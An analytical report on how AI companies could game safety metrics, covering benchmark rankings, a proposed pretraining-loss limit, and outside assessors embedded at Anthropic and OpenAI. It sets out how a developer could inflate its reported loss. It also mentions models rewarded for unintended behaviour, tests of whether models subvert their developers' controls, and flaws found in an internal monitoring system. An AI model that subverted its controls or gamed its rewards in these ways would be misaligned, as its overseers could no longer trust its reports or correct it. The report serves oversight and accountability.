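Older laws against deception apply to safety claims whether or not the claims appear in a framework. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the complaint alleges that the company launched ChatGPT deceptively and disregarded warnings about potential harm. Such cases concern what a company told its customers, so they are better suited to a claim like "this product is safe for children" than to a capability threshold that few customers have read.

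Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and OpenAI has filed confidential paperwork to do the same, as TechRadar reported. A listed company that misleads investors about something important to the share price can face the SEC and shareholders' lawsuits. The sums can be far larger than those under SB 53. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle SEC charges over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP was under pressure to report a low leak rate, as AI developers are to report low dangerous-capability scores. It had told investors that about 5,000 barrels were leaking a day, when according to the SEC its own data suggested the rate could be as high as 146,000.

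Vague statements are also safer under securities law. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit over an insurer's statements that it had policies for complying with regulations, partly because they were too general for investors to rely on. A promise to "take safety seriously" would probably also be too general. A 1995 federal law also protects listed companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful warnings, except those made in an initial public offering. A safety goal with a target date may qualify as a forecast, but a claim to have already met the goal would not.

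Two features of securities law could still make safety claims more honest. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million, so an employee who knows that a published test result is false has a reason to report it. Listed companies also have to describe their main risks to investors, and they rarely get into trouble for overstating them. But these rules protect shareholders, and if a developer hides a weak safety test result and the model sells well, shareholders lose nothing until the result becomes known.

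## Benchmark rankings and a proposed limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both interpreted ambiguities in their frameworks in their own favour, but neither episode proves that anyone skewed a test result. The evidence of metric management is clearer in the public rankings that developers use to advertise their models.

For several years the most watched benchmark ranking was Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

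### Twenty-seven private entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena had let some developers enter unreleased models under code names and then decide which to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Most smaller developers tested few or no private variants, and some did not know they could.

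A developer that enters many variants and publishes the best one can expect a higher rating even if the variants are equally good, because some will happen to draw more favorable voters. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, and their ratings differed by 17 points. In their simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the expected rating by about 100 points.

Large developers also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all data from the contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received less than a third. Developers can train on such data, and when the researchers did this with one model, its win rate on a set of similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

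Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking. LMArena replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and that any developer could use it. It said it publishes a rating only for the model a company releases, and that visitors keep voting on that model afterwards. It also objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck.

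The reply is partly right. Suppose voting luck alone gives a rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of 27 identical variants will look about 20 points better than it is, but that advantage fades as new votes arrive. If voters really do prefer one variant, it keeps its lead, and LMArena regards helping developers find that variant as a service to users. But the preferences of voters on one website are a narrow target, and a developer with 27 attempts can fit its model to them more closely than a developer with one.

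### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta then announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena rating of 1417, which put it second in the ranking. The announcement said the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which small print elsewhere described as optimised for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different model, which came 32nd when LMArena ranked it a few days later.

LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental version often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta replied that it tests many custom variants, and its head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that the company had trained the models on test questions.

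Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the Llama team and was leaving after disagreements with the company, so his account is not neutral, but it fits what outsiders could already see.

Meta's disclosure makes it hard to allege fraud. The entry was still metric management, because people read the ranking to learn how good the models available to them are, and Meta's entry did not show this.

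Developers want these scores to be high, but a safety limit would give them a reason to lower their scores using the same techniques. A developer could test 27 variants and report the weakest, or submit its least capable version and release a more capable one. Leaked test questions would no longer help it, since a model that has seen the answers looks more dangerous than it is.

### What pretraining loss measures

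In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which seems much harder to manipulate than a benchmark ranking. In pretraining, a model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers to maths problems, coding tasks and other requests. Pretraining loss measures performance in the first stage only.

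To measure it, testers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability, pᵢ, that it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Suppose the model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. The loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.92) / 4, or about 0.83. A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.3, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

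Measuring loss avoids some of the problems of testing for dangerous abilities, because the model can't refuse to answer and testers don't have to search for the prompt that gets its best performance. Loss is also far more precise than an estimate of the length of task a model can complete, since a developer can compute it to several decimal places. Replying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

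### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a modern AI system's abilities come from the intelligence it gains by learning to predict text, and that developers should therefore publish their pretraining losses. OpenAI published its own as a first step, although this let competitors see how its models compared with theirs.

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked pretraining loss privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has used a test set of internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities"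 between 0.70 and 0.68.

The differences in loss look tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by the token, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so the forecast for 0.70 is a guess based on one company's history.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI disclosed for 13 models, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Moving from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. At the later rate, moving from 0.76 into the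 window where OpenAI expects the next big change would take another five or six months.

The break could mean that AI has begun to speed up AI research, or it could have a more ordinary cause. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. A model known as Spud then appeared around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and used computing power that was already available. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

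The earlier part of the curve partly supports gw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss although they were nearly three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through reinforcement learning. Such a long flat stretch reflects OpenAI's difficulties more than a natural rate of progress, and it makes whatever came next look steeper.

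Some of the shape might also come from how the losses were measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for that. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that recent models train more on code, which would help them on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that such artefacts explain the break.

Broader capability indexes, which combine scores from many tests, did not show the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December. They suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output, for instance by working through a problem at length. The measure Pachocki wants to limit sped up sevenfold, while the usual measures of ability continued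 at their earlier pace.

### A limit tied to a milestone

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone". A developer can track a model's loss during training, so it could stop before reaching a limit.

Developers would then have two metrics to manage. A developer would want its reported loss to stay above the agreed limit, and one impatient to continue could declare that it had reached the monitoring milestone. The milestone would probably be the weaker constraint, since it could leave as much to a company's judgement as OpenAI's test of sufficient safeguards does. A milestone such as "our monitors catch 95% of planted sabotage attempts" would leave less to argue about, though whoever designs the attempts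 could make them easy to catch.

Pachocki's post acknowledges that losses are hard to compare between companies, that they don't correspond to particular dangers, that they ignore progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low they can go. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and three objections, which overlap with these points but go further.

### A weaker model that reaches the limit first

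The first objection is that pretraining loss cannot reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, but o1 scored much higher because of what OpenAI did after pretraining. The table gives the figures from Kaplan's post as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
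| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. The gap in loss between the two is larger than a year's progress at the rate METR measured before 2026. Anthropic also found that its Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had similar losses but benchmark scores of 130, 133 and 140.

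The index Kaplan uses also belongs to a company with a stake in the results. The research group Epoch AI produces the public version, which combines many benchmarks into one score using a statistical method from educational testing. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model card, Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added its own benchmarks, which make up most of the hundreds it now covers. Scores from Anthropic's version aren't comparable with Epoch's. If the tests lean towards the maths and coding problems that reinforcement learning improves most, they will overstate o3's lead over GPT-4.5. But they would have to be very lopsided to produce the whole 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, and anybody who used both models would have noticed the difference.

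Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on pretraining loss would miss. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He or she then fit a linear model to predict each reasoning model's score on Epoch's index from that loss and the reasoning model's release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued if loss had stayed constant (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

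The estimate also addresses part of Ord's worry. Ivanov measured loss on mixtures of web text, code and other material, all written after the models' training cutoffs, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the result. Ivanov also adjusted the losses to account for different ways of dividing text into tokens.

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov stresses that it may not carry over. Developers in the sample were free to improve pretraining, so the estimate reflects their gains from everything else when they had no special reason to concentrate on it.

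### Making a loss worse on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change how it trains its model or formats the test to raise its reported loss without weakening the model. This would take almost no effort.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which came out two days before Kaplan's post, gives an extreme example in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite.

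A smaller manipulation would also work. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and one in every thousand tokens of the test text contains a rare symbol. The developer trains the model to give that symbol a probability of one in 10³⁰. Each appearance then adds about 69 to the total loss, so the reported average rises by about 0.069, to 0.77. That puts the model back above the level on OpenAI's curve where the mathematical breakthroughs began, and a user who never needs the symbol would notice no difference.

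Anyone who checked the loss on each token would spot the trick immediately. Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect that companies would be caught in such blatant gaming and that the standard could then improve. For subtler cases, they want competent auditors to read the training code and look through the data. The auditors could also briefly train the model further to recover any prediction ability the developer had hidden. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, except that the auditors would restore any hidden ability before measuring the loss again.

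The harder cases are changes that a developer might make for good reasons. It might train a model to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, which could make the model worse at the one task the test measures. The developer might also change how it splits text into tokens, or add data that happen to harm the score. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear whether such a change counts as gaming. An auditor would have as little standing to object as a financial auditor whose client postpones research to meet a profit target.

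Companies also measure loss on different text. Each tests on its own code, so, according to Kaplan, outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A common limit such as 0.70 would mean something different at each company, and each could choose a test that suited it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. Ivanov's results suggest making it a broad mixture, because losses on mixtures agreed with each other better than losses on single sets of text did, and a developer would find it harder to do badly on everything.

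Even so, a pretraining loss is easier to check than most of what safety frameworks contain. Larsen and colleagues consider it less open to gaming than a promise to write a convincing argument for safety, and they are surely right. An auditor can rerun a loss calculation in an afternoon, but there is no calculation to rerun when a company judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

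### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third and most serious objection is that developers who may not improve pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes the post as saying, "That may be a more dangerous path". A model that is rewarded for results can learn to achieve them in ways its developer did not want. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

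The shift would resemble the one Cohen and colleagues reported after Sarbanes-Oxley, from biased accruals to real changes in the business. A developer that stops pretraining at the limit and spends the next six months on reinforcement learning has reported its loss correctly and would pass an audit of it. But the model would keep getting more capable during those months, and the limit exists to hold abilities back until monitoring improves.

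A company that cuts research to meet a profit target is worse off later, which discourages the habit. A developer that moves staff and computers into reinforcement learning gives up very little, since it would have done much of that work anyway, so the substitution could be larger than anything seen in accounting. It would also be easier to detect. Accounting researchers still disagree about whether real earnings management rose after 2002, because they have to guess what a company would otherwise have spent. A model that has improved through reinforcement learning, by contrast, does better on tests that anybody can run once it is public.

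By Ivanov's figures, the index would rise by 6.9 points a year instead of 13.3 if developers carried on as before with their pretraining loss fixed. If the effort they could no longer spend on pretraining made their other improvements 50% more productive, the index would rise by about 10.4 points a year, so the limit would slow progress by about a fifth. The 50% is an invented figure, and no published evidence shows what the real one would be.

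There may also be a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add to a given pretrained model. Larsen and colleagues say it is unclear how much reinforcement learning depends on better pretraining, but they find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could help build smarter ones despite the limit on pretraining loss. If they are right, the limit would slow companies down before that point but have little effect afterwards.

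### Progress saved up behind the limit

Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, and they would apply them all at once when the limit lifted. Lorica (2026) points out this consequence of Kaplan's argument in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

The jump could be large. If methods kept improving at the rate METR measured after February, a company could cut its loss by 0.156 almost immediately after a one-year limit ended, as much as seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Monitoring that was good enough when the limit lifted might then be out of date within weeks. OpenAI's curve may include a small jump of this kind, if gw is right that the company saved up two years of research before Spud. Larsen and colleagues add that other companies could steal the unused methods, or one company could break the agreement and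 catch up very fast.

They would nevertheless accept the limit. A later jump is a net harm only if it does more harm than the delay did good, and nearly every way of slowing AI development lets something accumulate, whether ideas, computing power or finished models waiting for release. They would much prefer to pair the limit with a second one on research into pretraining methods. That would reduce the accumulated progress, but it would be far harder to audit, because a researcher can keep a discovery in a notebook without changing any model's loss.

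### More numbers, more judgement

Kaplan does not reject limits. The post proposes tracking three things alongside loss: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also suggests combining these with Amodei's proposed waiting period between training a model and using it to build the next one.

The first of these would catch o3 as well as GPT-4.5, which closes the easiest way around the limit. But it brings back the problem of elicitation, which loss avoids. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research also still rest heavily on staff opinion. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would understate its result on the vaguest measure, so adding measures helps only if crossing any one of them triggers the limit. If a committee weighs them together, a reassuring paragraph about monitoring can outweigh a precise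 loss figure.

Each company also has reason to favour the measure on which it is furthest from having to stop. A limit on pretraining loss would favour a company that is strong in reinforcement learning over one that has just had a run of success in pretraining. OpenAI had just had such a run when it proposed the limit, which is some evidence of good faith. Since the curves are not comparable, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic would reach a common limit first, or which company's argument is more self-serving.

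Pachocki's proposal does not specify who would decide whether a developer had crossed a limit or reached the milestone. Sam Altman and Brockman wrote a second essay on 30 November, and according to The Rupture Brief, it names no outside verifier either. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party making those decisions. Kaplan's post does mention checks by outside evaluators, whom the companies would let work inside them.

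## Outside assessors inside AI companies

An AI developer's published test results don't show how hard the testers tried or what the company left out. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outsiders work inside their companies, where they can check both. These embedded assessors are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees, but some have far less.

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who has only the model can't see those procedures. The argument is sound, although Apollo,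 which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, stood to gain from it. OpenAI took Apollo on as an embedded assessor seven weeks later.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

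Anthropic compares the team to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower publishing rights, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard. Its website says it is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. AI companies do give METR free tokens to use their models, which it needs for its research. Anthropic therefore couldn't punish METR by cutting a fee, but it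 could withdraw METR's free tokens and access.

### A figure just under two

METR published its first results from this access on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

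METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4.

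Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI research at a doubling of the rate of AI progress. The public version of its August Risk Report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR could also read the private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes how the two differed in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a figure of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

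METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is the best evidence so far that an assessor inside a company can catch a figure presented too favorably. Anthropic's public sentence accurately reported its central estimate, but readers also need to know how uncertain that estimate is to judge how close the company is to the threshold. Anthropic had written down the uncertainty but left it out of the public version, and outsiders would have had no way to know this without METR.

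The models may still not have crossed the threshold. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help and at twice the old rate with it, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. If AI caused all of the acceleration, the multiple would be two. Neither figure settles whether the models crossed the threshold, because it is measured against an earlier baseline, the rate from 2018 to 2024.

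METR had found a smaller error in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey and, in summarising it, counted a missing answer as negative. The survey was also too small, and its questions too coarse, to provide much evidence about the level of risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

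### Four assessors at OpenAI

Altman made a similar pledge of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has a different subject and different terms.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab Transluce will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misbehaviour in its models. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many transcripts from past runs. They can ask for more, and they will publish a list of what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI had to approve each staff member. Transluce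 takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can disclose whether the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and can hear disputes about access.

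Apollo Research has a team of six embedded at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's four questions, including whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls and whether any model has tried to do so during use inside the company. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will see selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of what OpenAI changed during training, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

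Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo couldn't publish this if OpenAI declined to confirm it and Apollo found no log of it. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

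METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during training and choose its own priorities within that run. Earlier, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, and METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. This is the main published result from inside OpenAI. It predates the November agreements, and the new pilots had barely begun by early December.

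Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Its role is closer to a contractor's, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

None of this fulfills Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI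 replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has probably kept that promise, but so far it has not kept Altman's pledge. Mentioning only the easier promise in the announcement works much like lowering a profit forecast.

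### The assessors and the Gujarat audits

The Gujarat experiment made pollution auditors more honest by changing who chose them, who paid them, who repeated their measurements and what they earned for accuracy. The state could punish a plant for a bad reading. The table covers the same points for the assessors inside AI companies.

| | Who chooses? | Who pays? | Who re-measures? | What does accuracy earn? | What does a bad finding trigger? |
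|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Nobody outside the company so far | No reward announced | A public report, after which Anthropic mostly decides |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, including the individual staff | Not OpenAI, apart from computing, devices and workspace | Unknown | No reward announced | A full report to a board committee, then unknown |
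| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | No reward announced | A public report, then unknown |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors | Unknown | No reward announced | Unknown |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | No reward announced | Fixes by OpenAI's researchers, otherwise unknown |

Payment is the strongest part of these arrangements. The old auditors in Gujarat earned so little that many of them skipped the measurements, while METR and Transluce avoid that problem because they have other funding. But the company chooses the assessor in every row, and no agreement is known to include a routine second measurement.

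OpenAI could check how often its outside assessors agree fairly cheaply, because three of them are looking at overlapping kinds of misbehaviour. It could give two of them the same random fifth of the transcripts, have them grade it independently, and publish how often they disagreed. A high rate of disagreement would be useful to know about even if nobody had been dishonest, because it would show how far a single assessor's verdict can be trusted.

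### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, appeared in January 2026, before any of these arrangements. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much an audit can establish.

"Frontier AI Auditing" proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at those levels would assume even less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Depending on the level, auditors could get access to model internals, training processes, computing power allocation, decision records and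 interviews with staff.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for advanced developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's access at Anthropic probably comes close to AAL-2 in depth, but its published reviews cover only some of the risks the paper recommends auditing: misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. Transluce's pilot looks closer to AAL-1, since it examines a set of tests that OpenAI designed.

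Several of the paper's safeguards concern conflicts of interest:

- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.
- Payment would depend less on the audited company, although the paper leaves the method open.

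OpenAI's announcement includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so companies have begun to adopt some of the paper's advice. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper, and they would have more work if companies followed it.

It also argues that an audit finding should lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models 16 weeks after the date it applied to, and by then METR had already tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A "low risk" verdict that arrives after the next model is mostly useful for checking the company's candour.

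### Scoring the frameworks

Outsiders can also grade safety frameworks without working inside the companies. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

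Companies could easily start treating such a score as a target. If every criterion counted equally, a company at 35% could reach 52% by fully meeting about eleven more. Because the study graded documents, a policy team could do much of that by drafting new paragraphs. Some of those paragraphs would be worth having. A company that states a numerical risk tolerance and then keeps to it has raised its score in the way the researchers hoped.

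A company could raise its score by putting its most impressive commitments in a voluntary policy, while leaving them out of the framework that California can enforce with fines. Graders could prevent this by scoring only the enforceable document, or by scoring the two separately. Nobody appears to have shown that a company has edited a framework to please a grader, and since scores are so low, companies apparently haven't tried very hard to raise them.

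### Dependence on the company

A month before METR's team was announced, the blogger Gyges (2026) argued against the whole idea in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answering the title's question with "No". Gyges argues that METR has authority only as long as Anthropic allows it, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that the bank can't dismiss. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside.

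Gyges is right about authority, but METR's record is a fair answer to the concern about independence. Within a year, METR has said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, that Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold the company said they hadn't, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR's situation also differs from that of Gujarat's auditors, who competed for hundreds of plants. Nobody noticed when a plant switched to a more lenient auditor, but newspapers that cover AI would report it if Anthropic replaced METR.

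But METR has so far agreed with Anthropic that the risk is low. An assessor's independence is tested more when it wants to publish that the risk is high a week before a scheduled release. Under the current arrangements, the company would largely decide how to respond to that finding.

### Too few assessors

METR's work at Anthropic came to about half a person-year. METR, a small organisation, now assesses both of the leading American developers, and OpenAI's other three assessors are also among the few groups with the necessary skills. Choosing assessors by lottery, as Gujarat did, wouldn't achieve much with so few candidates. Cooling-off periods would reduce the number further, because many of the people who know how these models behave have recently worked for the companies that make them.

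*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations share the work or subcontract parts of it, and that an accreditation programme could help the field grow. Judging by METR's fundraising, money is less of an obstacle than it was. Training auditors takes longer than raising money, and rapid growth could produce auditors who merely complete checklists. Italy's experience with newly recruited auditors is mildly encouraging, but they audited town accounts, which are much simpler than an AI training run.

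### Evidence that others can't see

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although the company's October announcement described redactions as narrow. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

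On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, conceding that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic has a real argument for the redactions, since people worried about the speed of AI progress shouldn't want instructions for accelerating it to be published. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. Granting Byrne's second request would resolve most of this difficulty, because a committee can read a document without publishing it.

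Financial auditors keep their working papers confidential too. Investors accept this partly because an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board can read the papers and report on the auditor. METR has no inspector, but *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes one, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. If such a body could read METR's unredacted report, the public would have a second opinion on METR's work without seeing the confidential material. OpenAI's board committee will read Transluce's full report, but the committee is part of the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

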